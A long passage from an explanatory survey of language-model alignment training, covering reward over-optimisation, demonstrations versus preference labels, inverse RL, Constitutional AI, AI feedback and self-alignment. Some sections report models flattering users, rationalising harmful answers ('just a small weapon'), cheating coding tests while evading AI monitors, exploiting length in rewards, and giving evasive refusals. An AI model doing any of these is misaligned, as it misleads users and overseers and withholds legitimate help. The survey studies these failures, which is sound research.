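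$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

$d$ is the distance from the starting model, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta'$ reflects how quickly errors offset that improvement. The formula implies that quality returns to its starting level at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaked, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not clearly improve the best trade-off between quality and distance.

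The judge in that experiment was right by definition, but people may themselves prefer flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on pairs of replies to users who had stated a common misconception. In 95% of cases, the model scored a reply that agreed with the user above one that simply corrected the mistake. It did better when the truthful reply also explained why the user was wrong, but on the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher almost half the time.

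Some forms of flattery increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already flattering users when that stage began. The Gemini answers that opened by validating the user's feelings showed that demonstrations can teach the habit too. Preference training is a particular risk because it keeps strengthening whatever the raters reward. A user who has already decided to invent a work trip to avoid the wedding will probably be happier with a model that helps write the excuse, and a rater who imagines being that user might prefer that model too.

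### Training for a constitution, then against it

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested how well a trained character survives rewards that oppose it. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The model learned first from synthetic documents, then from demonstrations it had written with the constitution in its prompt, and finally from reinforcement learning on AI feedback, with Claude judging whether its answers followed the constitution.

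By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which it had rarely done before. It also cheated less on simple writing tasks with an exploitable scoring rule. It had lied less after the documents and demonstrations, but during reinforcement learning its lying returned almost to its original rate, even though honesty was one of the rules the judge was supposed to enforce. On a test of harmful actions by AI agents, two of the three versions of the constitution produced models that did somewhat worse than the original.

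The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, the models earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and lost reward for answering the same requests in plain form. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of new maths-style requests at the start and 82% within 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts held the rate of harmful answers to 65%. The delay was the same when the constitution left out the rule against harm, so that rule did not cause it.

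The models still reasoned about their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore the refusals.

In a second experiment, the models trained on coding tasks with a checkable reward that they could earn by cheating the tests. All the models learned to cheat on new coding tasks, and on one of the two coding evaluations, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating than of the original's. But the constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the original on the simple writing tasks, which were very different from the new training tasks. Their cheese preferences mostly survived, while their preference for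 America often faded.

Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference, whereas earlier work had found that explanations keep models from twisting the rules. Khursheed and colleagues ran the training only once for each version of the constitution, on one fairly small model, and deliberately used extreme rewards. Still, their results show a limit to the persistence that Anthropic reported for its constitution documents, where the later rewards had favoured good behaviour.

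### Refining, extending or overwriting

The effect of preference training therefore depends largely on how the reward relates to what the demonstrations taught. Suppose a model has learned to recommend an honest phone call about the wedding. If annotators also value honesty, preference training will refine this behaviour by making the model give its better versions of that advice more reliably, though with less variety. The same training extends the behaviour if the model becomes honest in cases no demonstration covered, such as turning down a job from a relative. This requires that the model sometimes gives honest advice in those cases and that the raters recognise it. The evidence for such extension is good where a program can check the answer, but much thinner for human preferences, where it rests largely on one test of multi-step instructions.

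If the raters prefer a comforting excuse, a little preference training may only soften the model's advice, but enough of it will make the model suggest the excuse instead of the phone call. The model might still endorse honesty while explaining why a small lie to a bride doesn't count as dishonesty.

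## Can demonstrations do the work of preferences?

A developer can turn a demonstration into a preference pair by having the model answer the same prompt. For example, if the writer advises phoning a friend about missing their wedding and the model advises blaming work, the developer can record the writer's answer as preferred without asking anyone to compare the two. The distinction between demonstrations and preferences therefore depends partly on which algorithm the developer chooses. But the developer is assuming that the writer's answer is better, and that assumption is reliable only while the writer gives better answers than the model.

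### Finding a reward that explains the examples

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward under which they come out best. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, apply it to language models in a loop:

1. The model answers the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. A reward model learns to score each demonstration above the model's own answer.
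3. Reinforcement learning trains the model on that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.
4. The improved model answers the prompts again, which gives the reward model closer comparisons to learn from.

The second step uses the ordinary reward-model loss, with the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

SFT raises the probability of the writer's words, regardless of what the model would have generated. IRL also lowers the probability of the model's own outputs, so it supplies some of the negative evidence that demonstrations lack. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives another reason to expect IRL to help. A model trained only to imitate can make a mistake that leads to a situation no demonstration covers, and its errors then build up. IRL trains on the model's own outputs, including these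 mistakes.

Both advantages depend on practical limits. For a fixed list of possible answers, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) shows that inferring a reward from demonstrations and then training on it produces the same model as SFT, one that gives each answer as often as the demonstrators did. If the reward could take any form and training were perfect, IRL would have no advantage over SFT. One likely source of any real gain is the one Swamy and colleagues proposed for preferences, which is that learning to judge answers well is easier than learning to write them well.

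### From 50,000 demonstrations to seven

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does not use a separate reward model. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) put each demonstration and the model's own answer into the DPO loss, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used 50,000 AI-written conversations that their 7-billion-parameter model had already been trained on with SFT. Over four rounds, its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, whereas further SFT on the full set of conversations added less than one point. By the second round, it scored higher than a copy trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. In one example, the model at first answered a question about commuting in Southampton with invented percentages, but after one round it gave no percentages, like the demonstration.

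Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapted the idea to a single person who can supply only a handful of examples. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. Brief SFT on the person's demonstrations produces the starting model, which also serves as the reference model throughout.
2. The model writes several answers to each demonstration's prompt.
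3. The algorithm ranks the demonstrations above all of these answers, and answers from later rounds above those from earlier rounds.
4. DPO trains the model on pairs drawn from this ranking. In 70% of the pairs, a demonstration beats a current answer. In 20% it beats an older one, and in the remaining 10% a newer answer beats an older one.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

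One round with ten answers to each of seven prompts yields 70 pairs of a demonstration and a current answer, with no extra human work. Pairing two of the model's own answers also requires assuming that the model improves each round, which Shaikh and colleagues found it usually did.

The researchers tested DITTO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that could already follow instructions. For each of 20 authors, they trained on seven texts and had GPT-4 judge which method's output sounded more like that author. They also asked 16 people to write four emails each and later to choose between emails generated by different methods, without knowing which method had produced which email. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

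| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user had refined | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except with GPT-4 given demonstrations, on emails and blogs. Participants could start from GPT-4's drafts and typically changed nearly half the text, so their demonstrations were partly edits of AI writing. In a separate test, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers collected all the model's answers at the start instead of drawing fresh samples during training. Updating the reference model each round, as SPIN does, lowered it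 to 45.8%, perhaps because the model overfitted to so few examples.

Another test compared demonstrations with preference labels from the same person, who supplied four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's answers. Training on the 500 labels did not bring the model close to the person's style. Even when the paired answers came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, 500 labels were not enough to match DITTO. If a professional charged $20 per demonstration and $4 per label, the four demonstrations would cost $80 and the 500 labels $2,000.

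This is the closest thing to direct evidence that one demonstration can be more useful than 100 labels, but it comes from one person and 20 test comparisons. The algorithms also differed, since DITTO kept sampling new answers while the labels came from a fixed set. The task also suits demonstrations unusually well, because a generic model rarely writes like a particular person, so choosing between two generic emails reveals little about that person's style.

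### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Zeng and colleagues tested their loop on larger sets. For summarisation, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Reddit-post summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After SFT, GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time, and IRL raised this to 33%. The reward model also became better at predicting human choices it had not been trained on. However, the larger model had itself been trained with RLHF on human preferences. The demonstrations therefore reflected earlier preference labelling, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer could do without such labelling.

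In a second experiment, they compared IRL with SPIN on AI-written conversations. The starting model scored 5.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. IRL raised the score to 6.60 over two rounds. SPIN raised it to 6.16, but the score then fell to 3.29. Chen and colleagues had run SPIN for four rounds without such a collapse, so it seems sensitive to the set-up. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) traces SPIN's instability to cases where the model's answer becomes identical to the demonstration. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

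In the same experiment, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing. A reward inferred from ordinary conversations may be a poor guide to requests that a model should refuse. Neither experiment compares IRL with preference training on a model of the same size. In the summarisation experiment, the model trained on human preferences was the much larger one that wrote the demonstrations, and the conversation experiment had no such model. The experiments show that IRL can get more from demonstrations than SFT does, but not that demonstrations can replace preferences.

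### One reward from both kinds of data

A developer who has both kinds of data can fit a single reward to them. In *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, the published version of the 2024 paper on joint learning, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this by adding the two losses. They argue that the usual two stages in effect add two separately estimated rewards, an implicit one from SFT and an explicit one from preferences, so a reward estimated from very few preference labels counts as much as one estimated from many demonstrations.

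Suppose that 700 of 1,000 demonstrations recommend phoning about the wedding and 300 recommend an apology by text, while nine of ten preference labels favour the apology. With the penalty set as in that analysis, the two-stage method multiplies the odds from each source, so the model recommends phoning only 21% of the time. Joint learning pools the demonstrations and labels, so the model recommends phoning 69% of the time. A developer could also reduce the influence of the ten labels by strengthening the penalty, but joint learning sets the balance automatically.

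The 2024 version tested this on Anthropic's public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A 1-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and a separate reward model scored the results. Joint learning scored 1.17 with 5,000 pairs and 1.19 with 10,000. Ordinary RLHF scored 0.71 and 0.90, so joint learning with 5,000 pairs did better than RLHF with 10,000. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 pairs, joint learning averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO.

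The demonstrations in the smaller experiment were the winning answers from preference pairs, so they already reflected people's preferences between answers.

### A reward made of eight readable features

A neural reward model's high scores for demonstrations don't show whether it has learned to reward the writers' honesty or just their punctuation. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) limits the reward to eight features of an answer: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, length, and the proportions of five topics. Its method, PARED, fits a simple classifier that uses these features to tell demonstrations from the answers of the model being trained. The more an answer looks like a demonstration, the higher its reward. The classifier is refitted as the model changes, and anyone can see how much weight it gives each feature.

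Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred a trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to the original.

| Training method | Without SFT first | After SFT on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the chosen answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
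| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best when applied after SFT, although the margins of error for its score and DPO's after SFT overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, it reached 65.5% after SFT, compared with 57.9% for SFT alone. But on a Gemma model, PARED after SFT scored 61.8%, below the 75.9% from training directly on the two scores. PARED needs no preference labels for the task, but it still relies on a form of AI feedback because two of its most important features come from a language model's judgements.

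The readable features helped the researchers diagnose a failure. When they kept the classifier fixed during training after SFT, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 because the classifier gave length a positive weight. The model's answers eventually scored higher than the demonstrations, but its win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier on recent answers stopped the growth. Removing length from the features was simpler and also stopped it, giving a win rate of 83.7% even with a fixed classifier.

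Another test shows that telling demonstrations from model answers is different from judging quality. Given a demonstration and an answer from gpt-oss-20b, the classifier scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the classifier chose the best of 16 answers from the same model, the AI judge preferred its choice to a random alternative only 58% of the time. The researchers suggest this was because the 16 answers were often too alike. People who label preferences usually compare two answers from one model, which is the harder of the two tasks.

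### When the demonstrator is no longer better

All these methods assume that the demonstrator's answers are better than the model's own, at least on average. This was a safe assumption in most of the experiments, because a much stronger model had written the demonstrations. In DITTO's tests it was true almost by definition, because the goal was to write like a particular person and that person had written the demonstrations. A developer who hires writers to improve an already capable general assistant can't be sure that the writers' answers will be better than the assistant's.

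As the model improves, more of the assumed labels become wrong. When the model's answer is as good as the demonstration, people would choose the demonstration only half the time, but the algorithm still labels it the winner in every pair.

Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the pushes in each direction cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training stops at that point, and they acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits performance. SPIN's gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 1.3 in the second. The model may produce an answer better than anything the writer would, such as offering to celebrate with the bride another day. The training would still push the model away from that answer, even though a person comparing it with the writer's could prefer it.

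Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can surpass the demonstrator under certain conditions. If the inferred reward captures what makes a person's emails good, such as directness, the model can become more direct than the person. But those conditions involve the person's true reward, which nobody can observe. PARED's model with the fixed classifier outscored its demonstrators by writing longer answers. A higher inferred reward can reflect either real improvement or this kind of exploitation, so somebody has to judge the new answers.

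Disagreement between demonstrators causes a different problem. Suppose half of them recommend phoning the bride and half recommend sending a letter. When the model suggests phoning, the algorithm marks that answer as worse than a demonstration recommending a letter, even though other demonstrators also recommended phoning. Over many pairs these effects cancel, and the model learns to give each answer half the time. The demonstrations don't show which answer is better, whereas people who compared the two might mostly agree.

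DITTO avoids the problem by training a separate model for each person. PARED fits a separate reward for each audience, and its win rates after SFT rose from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children. Both methods require knowing in advance whose standards apply. If one dataset mixes the letter-writers and the phone-callers without labels, neither method can separate them.

### One set of examples, several results

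In PARED's experiments, the same 4,000 demonstrations produced win rates from 46.9% to 85.8%, depending on how the researchers used them. In DITTO's user study, the same four emails produced a win rate of 55.5% with SFT and 68.8% with DITTO. A demonstration's value therefore depends on how researchers use it, even when the starting model, the test and the rest of the data stay the same.

Some methods get more from demonstrations than ordinary SFT does, without treating them as preferences. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) puts the demonstrated answer in the prompt of one copy of the model, the teacher. It then trains a second copy, the student, which sees only the question, to match the teacher's probabilities at each word. After "Tell her", the student can learn that "soon" is right and "gently" is also reasonable, which ordinary SFT would not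 teach it. Qwen and Llama models trained this way were more accurate on new tasks than those trained with SFT. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar teacher but trains the student on answers it writes itself. On a tool-use task, this beat both SFT and training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers.

The extra value requires more computing time. With seven demonstrations, DITTO took 15 minutes and SFT took two. Training so heavily on a few emails also damaged other abilities, and some of the models answered programming requests with a statement that they did not know how to write code. Switching off the added weights for such requests solved this.

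The studies of annotation budgets used SFT for all demonstrations. Their finding that preference pairs are a better use of the budget beyond about 1,000 examples therefore applies to SFT followed by preference training. A method that gets more from each demonstration could change that threshold.

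## How far can AI feedback and self-alignment replace human examples?

A developer who is short of human examples can have a language model write the answers, judge them, or both. In direct comparisons, AI preference labels have mostly worked about as well as human ones. It is harder to tell whether a model can do without human examples altogether, because the methods that come closest still rely on written principles, a starting model that people helped to train, or both.

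### Constitutional AI

In the best-known method, a model produces first demonstrations and then preferences. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted Anthropic's assistant to turn down harmful requests without asking people to label harmful answers. They began with a model that they had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it readily helped with harmful requests too. The first stage has four steps:

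1. The helpful model answers a prompt that invites harmful behaviour. When a user wants to get into a neighbour's wi-fi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. Given a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the model criticises its own answer, pointing out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the fault. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each prompt.
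4. SFT trains a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model is given both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, and picks one in a multiple-choice format. Its probabilities for the two options become the label, so a slight preference counts for less than a strong one. A reward model then learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues put the demonstrations first so that reinforcement learning would start from a model that already behaved more as they wanted.

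The method removed human labels for harmlessness, but it still relied heavily on people. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowd workers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the researchers wrote the principles and some worked examples of critiques and comparisons.

Crowd workers rated the model trained with AI feedback as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the test favoured it, because the researchers told these raters to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The human labels came from an earlier period, when workers had often rewarded dodging, so part of the AI-feedback model's advantage comes from the change in instructions. This is also a strength of the method,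 since changing the goal took a few new sentences rather than tens of thousands of new labels. Rewriting the principles also seemed to help when over-trained models became too harsh and began assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

The critiques were sometimes inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers about as well without them. Adding more principles made the revisions more varied but did not clearly make them more harmless.

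### Human labels and AI labels compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* makes a fairer comparison by changing only the source of the labels. Researchers at Google trained a small PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning, using either human preference labels or labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model, and human raters judged the results.

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the SFT model | 73% | 71% |
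| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

When raters directly compared the model trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, neither had a significant lead on summaries or helpfulness. The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time, and AI labels improved on that by twice as much as human labels did. However, this measure doesn't penalise unhelpful refusals, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

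The researchers estimated that an AI label would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The AI price includes labelling each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped to offset the models' tendency to favour one position.

The AI labels did not match human judgement better than human labels did. On summaries they agreed with human labels 78% of the time, which the researchers compare with the 73–77% agreement between human annotators. But the 78% covers only pairs where the annotators had been confident, which are presumably easier. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately on all three tasks than those trained on human labels, with the largest gap on helpfulness, at 68% against 76%. The language models trained with them were nevertheless as good, so a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality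 of the language model it helps train. Combining AI and human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

The experiment replaced the labels but kept the demonstrations. Before any reinforcement learning, the summarising model underwent SFT on Reddit posts with their authors' own summaries, drawn from a dataset of 123,000. The dialogue models started from a version of PaLM 2 that Google had already trained to follow instructions.

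### When the judge is stronger than the writer

In many open-source projects, AI models supply both the demonstrations and the preference labels, but the two don't always come from the same model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 had often written the demonstrations while GPT-4, a stronger model, had labelled the preferences. The apparent benefit of preference training might come simply from using GPT-4.

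To find out, they trained several pretrained models in different ways on the same set of prompts. For AI feedback, they used SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on pairs of answers to the other 90%, labelled by GPT-4. This generally beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone, often by more than ten percentage points of win rate. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat the AI feedback method for every pretrained model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the pairs, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

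The result is more striking because the test favoured preference training. The same model, with the same instructions, labelled the training pairs and scored the final answers.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the reweighting picture. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's typical answer ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even with perfectly accurate labels, a student trained on preferences between its own answers still did worse than one that had copied the teacher.

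Having an AI judge answers can also cost more than having it write one, because the judge has to read two answers. At the GPT-4 prices above, a label costs about six cents and a 300-token answer about two cents. But in Raghavendra and colleagues' maths task, where GPT-4o wrote full solutions, a label cost half as much as a demonstration.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending this challenge to human feedback, since people paid to write answers in bulk may write hasty ones yet recognise better ones when they see them. They also used a fixed set of pairs, whereas Swamy and colleagues got clearly better summaries from pairs that the model produced during training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* includes a case with no stronger model, in which the same saved copy of a small PaLM 2 model served as both the starting model and the judge, scoring answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Human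 raters preferred the trained model's dialogue to the original's 66% of the time. A judge can therefore help without being stronger than the writer, though a gain should be credited to preference training only when the demonstrations come from a model as strong as the judge. A developer whose own model is the strongest available has no better teacher to copy, so it needs to know how much a model can gain from its own judgements.

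### Three ways to train on self-made data

Self-alignment methods try to answer that question while cutting the human data as far as possible. They differ in what they keep.

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SELF-ALIGN, which still relies on a list of rules. Meta's pretrained LLaMA-65B generated a large and varied set of new prompts from 195 seed prompts. It then answered each new prompt with 16 rules and five worked examples in its context. The examples showed it how to note which rules applied before answering. In one, the assistant is asked who would be US president in 2025, and it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that it should be candid about this. SFT then trained the original model on the answers, without the rules or notes, so that it would behave the same way when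 given only a user's prompt. A last round of SFT made the answers longer.

The method uses only demonstrations that the model wrote itself, with no preferences. The share of harmless choices on a multiple-choice test rose from 71% to 91%, and the share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions rose from 57% to 72%. Vicuna, a much smaller model trained on ChatGPT's conversations, scored 84% on the misconceptions test, and GPT-4 also judged Vicuna's general answers better. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work and report that their model sometimes made things up, which violated its own principles.

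*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used more human data but had the model judge its own answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 highly rated human answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which were written by an earlier version of the model and kept only if they ranked answers as people had. The model then answered each new prompt four times, scored every answer out of five against a written rubric, and was trained by DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. After two such rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Adding the best answers as further demonstrations did not help, so the comparison with a worse answer was essential to the improvement.

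*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-Alignment Optimization, a method that removes human data from the alignment process entirely. A model plays thousands of characters and writes one request as each. It then answers each request twice, picks the better answer, and is trained on the pairs with SimPO. This training raised the length-adjusted win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 69.2%, close to the 72.4% the same model reached when trained on a large external preference dataset. It also preserved the model's average score on six other benchmarks, which training on the external dataset lowered by about four points.

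| | Human answers | Human judgements | Written guidance | Help from other trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A few worked examples | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | 16 principles at each stage | Started from a model trained by RLHF |
| SELF-ALIGN | 5 worked examples | None | 16 principles | None |
| Self-Rewarding | 3,200 | Rankings used to select 1,630 AI judgements | A five-point rubric | Llama 2-Chat wrote new prompts; Claude 2 helped decide when to stop |
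| Self-Alignment Optimization | None | None | Four criteria for judging | Started from models trained to follow instructions |

The last column includes a lot of human work. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on more than a million annotations, and Gemma-2-9B-it had been through all of Google's post-training before it generated its first request for Yin and colleagues. "Fully self-made" describes only the data in the final stage. SELF-ALIGN, which began from a model with no such training, comes closer to doing without other people's labels.

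### Where the new information comes from

When a model judges itself, nobody tells it anything new about what people want. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the simplest case, in which an answer's reward is just the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Putting that reward into the formula for the best possible model under RLHF gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\log \pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta\big)\;=\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

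When $\beta$ is 1, a round of training squares every probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives the right answer to a sum 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, a round raises the right answer to 69%. But if it answers the wedding question with a work excuse 50% of the time, a vague apology 49.99% and the honest phone call 0.01%, a round cuts the phone call from one reply in 10,000 to one in 50 million. This training makes a model more consistent, which helps only where its most likely answer is already good.

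In practice, self-judging methods ask the model to judge an answer, which is a different task from writing one. Because of the gap between producing and checking that Swamy and colleagues described, the model's judgement can draw on pretraining knowledge that it did not use when writing. This can improve its answers without giving it any new facts.

People also influence AI feedback by writing the rubric that the model uses to judge responses. The same model agreed with human rankings in 65.1% of pairs when it used Yuan and colleagues' rubric, but in only 26.6% when it used a rubric from earlier work. Adding the 1,630 human-checked judgements to the training data raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then added only three points. Most of what the model learned about judging came from people, and self-training applied it.

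A judge's quality also limits the result. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on pairs of answers, with either Gemma or Llama 3 8B as the writer and either as the judge. When Gemma judged Llama's answers, the win rate rose from 39% to 73%, almost as high as when Gemma judged its own. When Llama judged Gemma's answers, the win rate fell to 34%.

When a model judges its own answers, much of its apparent improvement can come from writing longer ones. The answers from Yuan and colleagues' model more than doubled in length over the two rounds. When Yin and colleagues trained Gemma always to prefer the shorter answer, its win rate fell to 3%, which shows how strongly the test rewarded long ones. Gemma's own verdicts produced a raw win rate of 74%, against 53% for GPT-4o's. After adjustment for length, the rates were 70% and 63%, and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts produced a slightly higher rate than Gemma's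 own. Only Yuan and colleagues' results had a human check, which the researchers did themselves on 50 prompts.

Adding more self-generated data helps little after a point. Gemma's win rate stopped rising at about 10,000 generated pairs. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024) found that as the number of pairs grew, their quality and variety fell, and the difference between the helpful and harmful answers became less clear.

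Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested whether a model's labels can improve without people. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's preference labels, used it to find and remove doubtful labels, and retrained it on the rest. After five rounds without human labels, its accuracy on Anthropic's public dialogue data rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. When people labelled a small batch of pairs in each round, its accuracy reached 87.7%.

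### Sending people to the hard cases

Those batches were not random. RLTHF uses the reward model's disagreements with its own training labels to decide which pairs a person should see:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair in a sample of the data, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. The algorithm ranks the pairs by how far the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Pairs with strong agreement are mostly right.
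3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the algorithm reverses the label. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look safe. The process then starts again from step 2.

The final reward model labels the full dataset for DPO. With human labels on 6% of the dialogue pairs, the trained model beat an SFT model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when people labelled every pair and 49.2% when GPT-4o did. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs gave 52.5%. On Reddit summaries, the methods ranked in the same order but the win rates were closer, ranging from 59.2% to 62.3%. Xu and colleagues think the method beat full human labelling because it also dropped noisy human labels.

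Labelling 100,000 pairs by hand at $0.67 each would cost $67,000. Labelling all of them with AI at $0.06 each, and 6% by hand as well, would cost about $10,000. The saving may be smaller on messier data. RLTHF's reward models reached about 90% accuracy on the dialogue data, while those in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained on full sets of human labels from the same source, reached 72–76%. The two studies probably did not test on comparable pairs, and Claude judged RLTHF's final win rates.

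A person who has studied an answer can also give written feedback on it, which carries more information than a label. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much a model could learn from a limited number of an expert's written assessments on tasks that no program can check. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In both cases, a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

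A weaker judge, based on the model being trained, supplied the rewards. Reinforcement learning against that judge soon leads to over-optimisation, so the researchers paused training at intervals to collect the expert's assessments of the model's latest outputs and update the judge. They measured success as a share of the improvement gained when the expert graded everything, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments.

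Fine-tuning the weaker judge on the expert's full written assessments recovered about 80% of the improvement in story-writing with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit, evidently because the scores lacked information that the expert's written reasons contained.

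Turning a few assessments into a written rubric was cheaper but less effective. For stories, it recovered up to 35% of the improvement with about 3,000 assessments. For research plans, it did no better than the unmodified weaker judge. Choosing which outputs the expert should assess made no difference, unlike in RLTHF, but a rubric drew on only ten assessments at a time, whereas RLTHF used thousands of targeted labels.

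Even with these savings, a human expert who spent 20 minutes on each of 3,000 assessments would need 1,000 hours. Because the experiments used a model as the expert, they do not show whether people's assessments, which may be shorter and less consistent, would work as well.

### From answers to principles and checks

For InstructGPT in 2022, contractors wrote and ranked tens of thousands of answers. Later that year, Constitutional AI replaced some of the rankings with 16 principles. By 2026, the leading developers relied more on written principles. Anthropic's researchers had Claude write and revise training conversations to fit its constitution, and Google DeepMind's team described the traits it wanted and had a model demonstrate them. Lambert describes AI feedback spreading similarly, from preference labels to general evaluation and then to rubrics that provide rewards on tasks without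 checkable answers.

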